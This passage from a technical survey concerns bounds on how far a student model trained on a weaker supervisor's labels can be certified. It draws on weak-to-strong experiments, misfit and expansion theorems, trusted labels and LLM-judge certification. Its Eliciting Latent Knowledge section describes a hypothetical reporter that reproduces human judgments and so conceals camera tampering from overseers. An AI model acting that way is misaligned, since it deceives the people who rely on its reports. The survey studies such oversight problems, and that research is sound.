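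A certificate that is valid in world A at 95% confidence must give an error bound of at least 10% for at least 95% of samples. Samples have the same distribution in world B, so the bound must be at least 10% just as often there, even though the student is perfect. A procedure that gave a bound of 1% in world B would give the same bound just as often in world A, where it would be false.

The argument applies to any student model. If two possible true labelings for a yes/no question differ on a share $\Delta$ of inputs, the model is right under one and wrong under the other on each of those inputs. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least $\Delta$, so the larger is at least $\Delta/2$, and no valid certificate can be smaller than that.

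It also shows that the upper end of the triangle inequality cannot be improved. If the company knows only that the supervisor is wrong on 10% of requests, it cannot rule out that all of those mistakes are on requests where the student agrees with the supervisor, so the first student's limit has to stay at 12%. The lowest limit any student could get is 10%, by copying the supervisor exactly. A student might be far better than its supervisor, but the company could not certify that from weak labels and the supervisor's error rate alone.

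Learning theorists have used this kind of argument for decades. In a theorem by Kearns and Li that Diochnos presents, two candidate rules differ only on one input, which makes up 5% of the distribution. An adversary who can replace just under 4.8% of the examples can insert copies of that input with the wrong label, so that both labels appear on it equally often whichever rule is correct. No learner can then guarantee an error below 5%, however many examples it gets. By contrast, a learner can tolerate random label flips at any rate below 50%. The argument extends to choosing among several weak supervisors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two worlds for this case that cannot be told apart using unlabelled data.

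### The human simulator and the direct translator

The best-known version of this problem in AI safety comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The predictor would have to represent the tampering internally to forecast the video correctly, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

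The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training labels come from people who have seen the video and the plan. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the diamond into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

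Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 100 wrong. An ideal human simulator agrees with every label, so its true error is 10%. A direct translator that is always right disagrees with 10% of the labels. A certificate computed from these labels would therefore rate the human simulator above the direct translator, and training would favour it too, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Adding more videos with the same kinds of mistakes would only make this result more certain.

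If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them perfectly. A low certified error would then be true for both, but only for videos that people can judge. The reporters give different answers about plans too sophisticated for people to follow, which are the plans the developers wanted a reporter for. Error-free labels would also be hard to get. Christiano and colleagues consider a case with a billion labels, which would need an error rate of around one in a billion. They think this might be achievable with enough care, perhaps by finding and rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter.

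A better supervisor helps only up to a point. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes having a person plan the tampering and then label the resulting video, since the planner knows about tricks that an observer would miss. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that no person could understand.

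### Does training favour the truth?

The usual reply is that training has an inductive bias, which means it favours some of the models that fit the labels over others, and a correct model may be among those it favours. A large model pretrained on vast amounts of text may already represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and training could more easily teach it to use that difference than to reproduce the supervisor's odd pattern of mistakes.

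Some evidence supports this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no outside labels. It searches for labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can easily predict from one another. The method was 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, as good as training on correct labels, while human annotators were about 60% accurate. But when the "correct" answer was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. The method finds distinctions that are already prominent in the model, so it can miss the truth when another distinction is more prominent.

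Canavan and colleagues tested that weakness. They took school mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked for the factual correctness of political statements, nearly every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than truth. They did not test students trained on a weaker model's labels, so this is only indirect evidence about the company's case. It does show that a bias can favour the truth on standard benchmarks and something else on a harder task, where people without correct labels might not notice the change.

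Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to bias training towards reporters that translate directly. They considered penalising complicated reporters, since a direct translator might be simpler than a full simulation of human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translation could be the more complicated task. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, and the objection that a human simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random variation.

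Putting the bias into a PAC-Bayes prior would not be enough either. A prior that favours the direct translator gives it a smaller penalty, but the theorem still bounds disagreement with the weak supervisor's labels.

The company would need a proved upper limit on $c$, the share of requests that student and supervisor both get wrong. Suppose a theorem guaranteed that $c$ is at most 2% for a student trained on this supervisor's labels. The supervisor is wrong on 10% of requests, so with a disagreement of 12%, the student's true error would be at most $12-10+2\times2 = 6\%$, instead of 22% without the theorem.

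Such a theorem could not hold for every possible truth. Training on the same data produces the same student in world A and world B, so a bias toward refusing the coded requests lowers its true error in one world and raises it in the other. The theorem would have to state which truths it covers, and the company would need a reason to believe that what it means by "harmful" is one of them.

Pretraining may let the student distinguish the two worlds. If the code is a real one, the student's pretraining data may include text that explains it, and the student may be able to read requests that the supervisor cannot. The two worlds then differ in the readable content of the coded requests, so they no longer produce the same data. This seems the best reason to expect a student to be right where its supervisor is wrong. A certificate based on it would require proving how often the student uses such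 information, and that training on thousands of wrong labels does not teach it to ignore what it can read. Existing theorems instead rely on assumptions about the structure of the data. Lang and colleagues, for example, assume that mislabelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours, which makes the mistakes harder for a student to copy.

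## Bounds for students that outperform their supervisors

Students trained on a weaker model's labels often become more accurate than that model, so they cannot have copied all of its mistakes. Several theorems since 2024 give conditions under which a student must outperform its supervisor. They could give the company the proved limit it lacks on how much of the smaller model's error its student inherits, but each depends on assumptions about the ground truth, the data or the student.

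### The weak-to-strong experiments

The standard experiment comes from a team at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels and called its performance the strong ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes as

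$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. If the company's supervisor is 90% accurate and the ceiling is 98%, a student with a PGR of 0.5 is 94% accurate, so it is still wrong on 6% of requests.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The results varied a lot between tasks.

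| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 yes/no language tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to the company's problem and had the worst results. With a PGR of 10%, the company's student would be wrong on 9.2% of requests, hardly better than its supervisor's 10%.

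Burns and colleagues found simple changes to training that helped on some tasks, but nothing they tried worked on every task. On the language tasks, they added a term to the loss that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when those contradict the weak labels. This confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On chess, they got better results by training a chain of increasingly large models, each on the previous model's labels.

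With ordinary fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. By the triangle inequality, such students must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

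Later experiments showed the same weakness. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models to pick the more harmless of two responses. With enough extra training, the largest GPT-2 model became less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which scored 90.95%. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining, and the change was abrupt.

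Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may be easier than the problem it stands for. Their students were trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, but such text may not exist for superhuman abilities. Future models may also imitate people more easily than today's large models imitate small ones.

### The misfit inequality

The best-known theorem about these gains is from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It applies to models that output a number, such as a harm score for each request, and it measures error by the squared loss. Write $f^*$ for the correct score, $s$ for the supervisor's, $h$ for the student's, and $\|f-g\|^2$ for the average of $(f(x)-g(x))^2$ over requests. The misfit is $\|h-s\|^2$, the student's remaining error against its supervisor's labels. Under the theorem's assumptions,

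$$\|h-f^*\|^2 \le \|s-f^*\|^2-\|h-s\|^2$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's misfit to the weak labels is 0.05, the student's error is at most $0.20-0.05=0.15$. The guarantee improves as the student fits the weak labels less closely, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the certificates in earlier sections.

The inequality follows from a geometric argument. Each scoring function can be treated as a point, with the root of the average squared difference as the distance between points. The theorem assumes that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Training finds the point in the set nearest to the supervisor, called the projection. If the truth is also in the set, the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90 degrees. If the angle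 were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would stay in the set and be closer to the supervisor, so the student would not be the nearest point. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which is the inequality.

The algebra is just as short. Expanding the supervisor's error around the student gives

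$$\|s-f^*\|^2=\|h-s\|^2+\|h-f^*\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[(h-s)(f^*-h)]$$

so it is enough to show that the last term is not negative. For $t$ between 0 and 1, the function $h+t(f^*-h)$ is an average of the student and the truth, so it lies in the convex set. It can't be nearer to the supervisor than $h$ is, and therefore

$$2t\,\mathbb{E}[(h-s)(f^*-h)]+t^2\|h-f^*\|^2\ge 0$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves the term that had to be non-negative.

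Convexity is realistic if the company freezes the pretrained network and trains only its last linear layer. If that layer is unrestricted, the inequality becomes an equality. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student's features can express, which the student copies completely, and a part that they cannot, which is the misfit. In the example, the student's error is 0.15 and the misfit is 0.05. To outperform the supervisor, the student therefore needs features that can express the truth but not all of the supervisor's mistakes. If the student can represent its supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero and the student does no better than the supervisor.

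Even when the inequality holds, a limit on average squared error only weakly limits wrong decisions. If the correct score is always 0 or 1 and the company refuses requests that score above 0.5, each wrong decision has a squared error of at least 0.25. The error rate is then at most four times the average squared error, so a limit of 0.15 still allows the student to be wrong on up to 60% of requests.

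### When misfit means failure

The inequality is unsafe to rely on when the student's model class does not contain the true function, because the student's misfit, or disagreement with the supervisor, can then come from a failure to learn. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 200 of 1,000 requests and every score is 0 or 1, so that mean squared differences are rates of disagreement. One student corrects 50 of the supervisor's mistakes and copies its other labels. Its misfit is 0.05 and its true error is 0.15, as the formula gives. Another student copies all 200 mistakes and adds 50 of its own on Portuguese requests, because its features do not distinguish harmful from harmless requests in that language. Its misfit is also 0.05, but its true error is 0.25.

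These are the two ends of the range that the triangle inequality allows. Assuming that the class contains the truth rules out the student with the Portuguese problem, but the company could not tell from the weak labels which student it has.

Charikar and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in simulations. When an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer student, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened when the two-layer network supervised the eight-layer one after both were pretrained on very little data, because the larger network then learned worse features. So the company can't assume that its student is the stronger model just because it is bigger.

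They also prove a version for a student whose class only comes close to the truth and which trains on a finite sample. If the best model in the class has a squared error of $\varepsilon$ and there are $n$ weak labels, the bound gains terms of order

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad \left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the class. The theorem leaves the constants in front of these terms unspecified. If they were all 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would add 0.10, and the last term would add 0.074 for the company's 100,000 requests at 95% confidence. Either one would cancel the 0.05 gained from the misfit.

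The simple inequality works better as a rule of thumb than as a certificate. In one experiment, Charikar and colleagues trained a model to predict a chemical property of molecules, using labels from each of eight smaller models in turn. In all eight cases, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 3% to 16% lower than the student's true error. However, the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest true error.

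### From scores to classification

An assistant that refuses or answers is a classifier, and developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to this case. They use the fact that the projection argument also holds for Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes both squared distance and KL divergence. With $\mathrm{XE}$ for cross-entropy and each model giving a probability of "refuse", the result is

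$$\mathrm{XE}(f^*\|h)\le \mathrm{XE}(f^*\|s)-\mathrm{KL}(h\|s)$$

The order of the arguments in the last term matters because ordinary training on weak labels minimises $\mathrm{KL}(s\|h)$, while the theorem requires the student to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(h\|s)$. The theorem also assumes a convex set, which the probabilities from a single linear layer do not form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of $k$ output layers, which adds an error term of order $1/\sqrt{k}$.

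They tried this with 100 output layers on four language datasets and two image datasets. The students had a lower test loss than their supervisors, and students with more misfit tended to have lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so the inequality would have overstated the improvement. They attribute much of this to the student's model class not containing the true function. When they measured loss against the predictions of the best strong model instead of the correct labels, misfit and gain matched more closely. This helps explain why the inequality failed, but the company needs a bound that holds when loss is measured against the correct labels.

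Lower cross-entropy does not guarantee fewer mistakes either, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge. For example, if a supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 51% on nine of ten requests and 1% on the tenth, it is right nine times and has an average loss of 1.07. A student that gives the correct answer a probability of 49% on every request has a lower loss, 0.71, but is wrong on all ten.

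### Neighbours that make mistakes hard to copy

Lang and colleagues work directly with error rates, and they do not need a convex class. They start from the failure of an earlier bound, which Fu and colleagues published in 2020. In a simple two-class case, it limits the student's error, on inputs that the supervisor labels, to

$$4\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the supervisor's own error rate. For a supervisor that is wrong on 10% of inputs, this gives 36%. The limit exceeds $\alpha$ whenever $\alpha$ is below 75%, so it could never show that a student had improved on a useful supervisor.

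This bound holds for every kind of student, and no such bound can be lower than the supervisor's error rate $\alpha$. Lang and colleagues give the example of a supervisor that marks a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly, including its mistakes, so its error rate is also $\alpha$.

Their own theorem uses similarity between inputs. Each input has a neighbourhood, such as all its fluent paraphrases. If a mislabelled request has many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that treats neighbours alike can copy the mistake only by getting those neighbours wrong too. Training discourages this because the student would then disagree with the supervisor on those neighbours.

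Expansion makes "many neighbours" precise. It is defined here on the requests that should be refused, of which the supervisor mislabels a share $\alpha$. The condition applies to every sufficiently large set of correctly labelled requests that some possible student would get right while answering all their neighbours the same way. If such a set contains a share $u$ of the correctly labelled requests, its neighbours must include more than a share $cu$ of the mislabelled ones. With $c=0.8$, for example, the neighbours of a set containing half of the correctly labelled requests must include more than 40% of the mislabelled ones.

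Let $d$ be the student's disagreement with the supervisor on these requests, and $\nu$ the share of them for which the student answers at least one neighbour differently. If $d$ and $\nu$ are not too large, the student's true error on these requests is at most

$$d+\alpha\left(1-\frac{3c}{2}\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\nu$$

Without expansion, $c$ is zero and the first two terms add up to $d+\alpha$, the upper limit from the triangle inequality. Expansion lowers the second term and can make it negative. With $\alpha=10\%$, $d=8\%$, $c=0.8$ and $\nu=2\%$, the three terms are 8, −2 and 0.5 percentage points, so the limit is 6.5%, compared with 18% from the triangle inequality.

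This form of the theorem still can't certify a very good student. A perfect student disagrees with the supervisor wherever the supervisor is wrong, so $d=\alpha$. If the class contains a perfect student that treats all neighbours alike, $c$ is below 1 and the limit stays above $\alpha/2$. With this supervisor, the company could not certify an error rate below 5% even for a perfect student.

### Average-case robustness

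Almost any request probably has some odd rewording that changes a model's answer, so requiring the same answer for every paraphrase is unrealistic. Lang and colleagues therefore also prove the theorem for students that are robust on average. They call a student $\eta$-robust on a request if it answers a random neighbour of that request differently with probability at most $\eta$. If the student answers a random request and a random neighbour of it differently with probability $\gamma$, Markov's inequality implies that it is $\eta$-robust on at least a fraction $1-\gamma/\eta$ of requests.

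The company can estimate $\gamma$ without trusted labels by paraphrasing requests and comparing the student's answers. If 1% of pairs get different answers and $\eta$ is 10%, the student is 10%-robust on at least 90% of requests. The remaining 10% replaces $\nu$ and adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the limit when $\alpha$ is 10%.

In exchange, the data must satisfy a stronger form of expansion. A set's neighbourhood must remain large even after ignoring up to a share $\eta$ of its connections, weighted by probability. Otherwise, a few rare paraphrases could provide all the links between correct and incorrect labels, and a student could treat only those paraphrases differently.

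### Checking expansion on data

Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is, in principle, enough to check expansion. Their theorem requires expansion only for sets that some student in the class can produce, so the sampling error depends on the complexity of that class, much as in an ordinary generalization bound. Finding neighbours is harder because a random sample of reviews will rarely contain two paraphrases of the same review, so Lang and colleagues generate the neighbours with a language model.

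They tested this on IMDb film reviews, with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule as the supervisor. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers. The bounds in the table come from a tighter version of the theorem, and the student's errors are the worst of five training runs.

| Reviews that are really | Expansion $c$ | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Bound | Student's true error |
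|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The theory distinguished the two cases correctly. The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones. A bound of 5% for a true error of 4% is also much tighter than most bounds in this field.

The check is not a certificate, though, because the value of $c$ should come from the worst set that any student could produce, and finding that set is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues instead trained the classifier on many different samples and took the lowest expansion they saw. They may have missed a worse set, in which case the true $c$ is lower and the bound is too optimistic. The check also requires correct labels to identify which reviews the supervisor mislabelled.

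For the company, the result depends on what counts as a neighbour. If the supervisor mislabels every request written in a code it can't read, and the only neighbours of those requests are each other, then $c$ is zero and the theorem does not help. But Lang and colleagues allow any symmetric definition of a neighbourhood, so the company could pair each coded request with its plain-text version. If the supervisor labels the plain versions correctly, expansion could be high. The company could then test, without trusted labels, whether the student answers both versions the same way. This seems the most practical idea in the theory so far, though it works only for codes the company already knows about.

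### Upper and lower bounds without structure

Yao, Yang and colleagues ask for less. Their bound has no convex class and no neighbourhoods, and it limits how far the student's loss can be from the supervisor's in either direction. With KL divergence as the loss and $\gamma$ now standing for the smallest probability that any model gives to any answer,

$$\big|\mathrm{KL}(f^*\|h)-\mathrm{KL}(f^*\|s)\big|\le \frac{\sqrt2}{\gamma}\ln\frac1\gamma\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(s\|h)}$$

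The lower bound, like the one from the triangle inequality, means that a student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, although training minimises that disagreement. The upper bound guarantees that a student close to its supervisor is not much worse than the supervisor.

However, the bound is too loose to be usable. With $\gamma=0.01$, the constant is about 650, so a disagreement of 0.01 nats allows the two losses to differ by 65 nats, while the largest possible loss is only 4.6 nats. A more direct proof using Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability in terms of KL divergence, reduces the constant to $1/(\sqrt2\,\gamma)$, or about 71. The bound is still vacuous because it allows a difference of about 7 nats.

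Their bound on calibration is more informative. For yes/no decisions, the calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(s\|h)}}$. With the same disagreement of 0.01 nats, this limit is 10 percentage points. A student that closely fits an overconfident supervisor will therefore be overconfident too.

### Which errors students inherit

Theoretical work from 2026 examines more closely which of a supervisor's errors disappear in training, mostly using simple models in which one can calculate the student's error exactly. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, a student with less training than its supervisor can have a lower risk, because the shorter training leaves out noise that the supervisor picked up in the less important directions of the data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026)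 finds that the student may not need any built-in advantage. If student and supervisor solve the same kind of regression, a student with $m$ weak labels can only reach solutions in an $m$-dimensional space, so it cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly. This fits a remark by Burns and colleagues that with unlimited weak labels, ordinary fine-tuning should lead to perfect imitation.

The gains in such models can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which the student is wider than its supervisor. For one type of target function, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. For other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or absent.

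Yao, Wang and colleagues model pretraining by starting the student near the correct parameters. Let $r$ be the student's distance from those parameters. They prove that the pull of training towards the correct parameters is at least $\mu r^2-\phi r$, where $\mu$ depends on the shape of the loss and $\phi$ bounds the supervisor's bias. This lower bound is positive only while $r$ exceeds $\phi/\mu$. The student therefore improves quickly at first and then stalls at a distance set by the supervisor's bias, and more weak labels do not guarantee further progress.

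In all of these models, the student avoids the supervisor's errors when it cannot express them or does not have time to fit them. This helps with errors that look like noise, but a blind spot can produce errors that are easy to learn. "Answer every request in this code" is a simple and consistent rule, and a large model could learn it from a few hundred examples. Similarly, in Burns and colleagues' early experiments with artificial supervisors, students improved more when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

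Confident mistakes are worse still, because the common precaution of training only on labels the supervisor is confident about does not remove them. Suppose that 5,000 of the company's 100,000 requests are in code, and the supervisor marks them all "answer" with 99% confidence. If the company discards the 20,000 least confident labels, all the coded requests remain, and their share of the training set rises from 5% to 6.25%. The confidence loss might help if pretraining already inclines the student to refuse coded weapons requests, but it would presumably reinforce the mistake if pretraining inclines the student to answer them.

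### What the company would have to assume

The table sorts the ingredients of each bound by what it would take to obtain them.

| Bound | Measurable without trusted labels | Measurable with trusted labels | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | misfit | supervisor's squared error | convex class that contains the truth, training that finds the best fit |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju | misfit, as $\mathrm{KL}(h\|s)$ | supervisor's cross-entropy | class that contains the truth, training that finds the best fit, enough output layers |
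| Lang and colleagues | disagreement, consistency across neighbours | supervisor's error rate, expansion on the sets tried | no untried set expands less |
| Yao, Yang and colleagues | disagreement, smallest probability $\gamma$ | supervisor's loss | nothing further, but the bound is vacuous |
| Yao, Wang and colleagues | number of weak labels, learning rate | none for a real language model | idealised inputs, limited supervisor bias, a start near the truth |

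The random-feature and regression results also assume a particular distribution of inputs, so they predict trends but do not give a number for the company's assistant.

The first four bounds need the supervisor's true error, and measuring it requires trusted labels. Anyone with such labels could test the student directly, an objection Kirsch and Gal raised about calibration.

The theorems are more useful for requests that nobody can label reliably. The misfit inequality still guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor by at least the misfit, which the company can measure from weak labels alone. A misfit of 0.05 would mean that the student's squared error is at least 0.05 lower than the supervisor's, whatever the supervisor's error is. But the company would have to assume, without being able to check, that the student's class contains the truth for those requests. If it does not,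 the student's error could instead be 0.05 higher than the supervisor's.

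## Using a small set of trusted labels

The theorems on students that outperform their supervisors rely on assumptions about the true labels, and the company cannot confirm those assumptions with weak labels. Trusted labels, which the company is willing to treat as correct, can replace some of them. If experts can label 500 requests, the company could use those labels to choose a supervisor, calibrate a judge, audit the supervisor or test the student, and these uses would differ greatly in value.

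### The same data, opposite advice

Li and Cai construct a case in which one trusted label decides whether weak supervision helps at all. Each request has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each of which is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The correct score for a request is one of

$$f_+ = \tfrac12 u + v \qquad\text{or}\qquad f_- = -\tfrac12 u - v,$$

depending on which of two worlds the company is in. Two supervisors give the same scores in both worlds:

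$$g_1 = 2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v$$

The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so when it trains on a supervisor's scores, it reproduces them without the $v$ term.

The features are independent, so the average square of any combination is the sum of its squared coefficients. In the plus world, supervisor 1 differs from the truth by $1.5u+z$, an error of $2.25+1=3.25$. The student drops the $v$ term, which the supervisor had right, so its error is higher, at 4.25. In the minus world, the supervisor has the wrong sign on $v$ and differs from the truth by $2.5u+z+2v$, so dropping $v$ gives the student a lower error than the supervisor.

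| Supervisor 1 | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training the student | −1 | 3 |

For supervisor 2 the two columns swap. Without trusted labels, everything the company can see is the same in both worlds, including the requests, both sets of weak labels and any student it trains. So any procedure that uses only this information to predict whether supervisor 1 helps must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained does not always help either. Li and Cai give a similar example in which each supervisor fits the truth as well as its own features allow.

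A supervisor with a large gain can still produce a poor student. In the minus world, supervisor 1 has a gain of 3 and produces a student with an error of 8.25. Supervisor 2 has a gain of −1, but its student's error is 4.25. The company wants the better student, so it should not choose a supervisor by its gain.

### How many labels settle the choice

The correct score in one world is the negative of the score in the other and is never zero, so a single exact label identifies the world. Real labels are noisy, and the company will not usually know that there are only two possibilities. For $m$ supervisors, Li and Cai prove that the signs of all the gains come out right with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of trusted labels exceeds

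$$\frac{8\tau^2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the smallest gain and $\tau$ measures how much the quantity estimated from each label varies. If the labels in the example have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, $\tau^2$ is 1.25 and $\gamma$ is 1. At 95% confidence, 44 labels are then enough to get both signs right. The company does not know $\gamma$ in advance, though, and to be sure of a proof that the signs are right it would need four times as many, or 176. Halving the smallest gain quadruples both numbers.

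The number of trusted labels needed depends less on how many supervisors there are than on whether their gains depend on the same unknown part of the truth. In simulations, it stayed at about 100 to 110 labels as the number of supervisors rose from 2 to 256, if all the gains depended on the same unknown. When each gain depended on a different unknown, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

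Choosing the best mixture of supervisors also takes few trusted labels. The expected excess error over the best mixture is at most $v_0^2(m-1)/n$, where $m$ is the number of supervisors, $n$ is the number of trusted labels, and $v_0^2$ is an upper bound on the labels' average squared size. With five supervisors, $v_0^2=1$ and 400 labels, the bound is 0.01, regardless of how many features the student has.

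These results cover squared error and students that are linear in their training labels, such as a frozen network with a trained last layer. All the experiments use synthetic data. The theory supports no definite conclusions about a fully fine-tuned language model, but it does suggest that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to the student. In the simulations, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.34 when the supervisors' errors had structure, compared with 0.70 when they did not.

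### Certifying with an imperfect judge

Choosing a good supervisor does not certify the student. To certify a model, *Noisy but Valid* combines a few human labels with many verdicts from a language-model judge. Its test assumes that the model's failure rate $R$ is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and certifies the model only if the data make this implausible.

Two numbers describe the judge. Its true positive rate, $T$, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate, $F$, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. The judge therefore flags a share

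$$R_J = TR+F(1-R)$$

of all outputs. If $T$ is larger than $F$, this share rises with $R$, so a threshold on true failures converts into a threshold on flags:

$$\alpha' = F+(T-F)\,\alpha$$

The test has three steps.

1. Run the judge on the human-labelled outputs, and estimate $T$ from the $n_1$ real failures and $F$ from the $n_0$ acceptable outputs.
2. Put these estimates into the formula for $\alpha'$.
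3. Run the judge on $n_J$ further outputs, and certify the model if the share flagged is below a passing mark somewhat lower than $\alpha'$.

The reduction in the last step allows for chance in all three samples. At 95% confidence the passing mark is

$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\alpha^2\,\frac{T(1-T)}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{n_0}}$$

Adding judge verdicts shrinks only the first term under the root. The other two terms depend on human labels, so they limit how much the judge can help.

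The paper calls its control of false certification a finite-sample guarantee, but the proof uses a normal approximation. The theorem limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model to 5% plus terms of order $1/\sqrt{n_J}$, $1/\sqrt{n_1}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, with unspecified constants. With ten real failures, $1/\sqrt{n_1}$ is 0.32, so the theorem guarantees very little. The paper acknowledges that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or calibration sets are tiny, and suggests using exact binomial limits instead.

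### Experiments and the oracle gap

*Noisy but Valid* reports experiments with simulated judges, two collections of toxic or hateful comments, and SafeRLHF, a set of model answers with human safety labels. The simulations used a 25% threshold, 100 human labels, and 10,000 judge verdicts. The rate of false certifications stayed near the intended 5%. Testing with the judge certified more of the safe models than testing directly on the human labels, but only when the judge was accurate.

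Two draws of 25 human-labelled comments show how the tests can fail. In both, a hate-speech classifier had a true error rate of 41% and the threshold was 30%, so neither test should have certified it. One draw happened to contain only three of the classifier's errors, so direct testing certified the classifier, but the judge-based test did not. In the other draw, the judge's estimated false positive rate was 53%, which raised the converted threshold to 67%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the comments in the large sample, just below the passing mark, so the judge-based test certified the classifier, while direct testing did not.

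For comparison, the paper also reports results for an oracle version of the test, which uses the judge's exact $T$ and $F$. It beat every practical method, and the paper calls the difference the oracle gap. The gap comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates, so the main way to narrow it is to collect more human labels. The company could also assume limits on $T$ and $F$ based on past experience, but if the judge's actual values fall outside those limits, the test may certify unsafe models too often.

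### A 1% threshold

The judge-based test works much less well when the company needs a low failure rate. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The company estimated these rates from 10 unsafe and 1,000 safe outputs. The converted threshold is

$$0.05+0.85\times0.01=5.85\%$$

With 100,000 judge verdicts, the square root is about 0.0069 and the passing mark is about 4.7%. The judge would still flag 5% of a perfectly safe model's outputs, which is above the mark. The estimate of $F$ varies between calibration sets, so such a model would fail about two times in three rather than always.

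Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty in $F$. The shortage of unsafe examples adds little, because the formula multiplies the uncertainty in $T$ by $\alpha^2$, which is 0.0001 here. For a perfectly safe model to pass 95% of the time, the company would need about 8,000 safe calibration outputs, even with unlimited judge verdicts. If it knew the judge's rates exactly, the passing mark would be 5.7% and a perfectly safe model would almost always pass.

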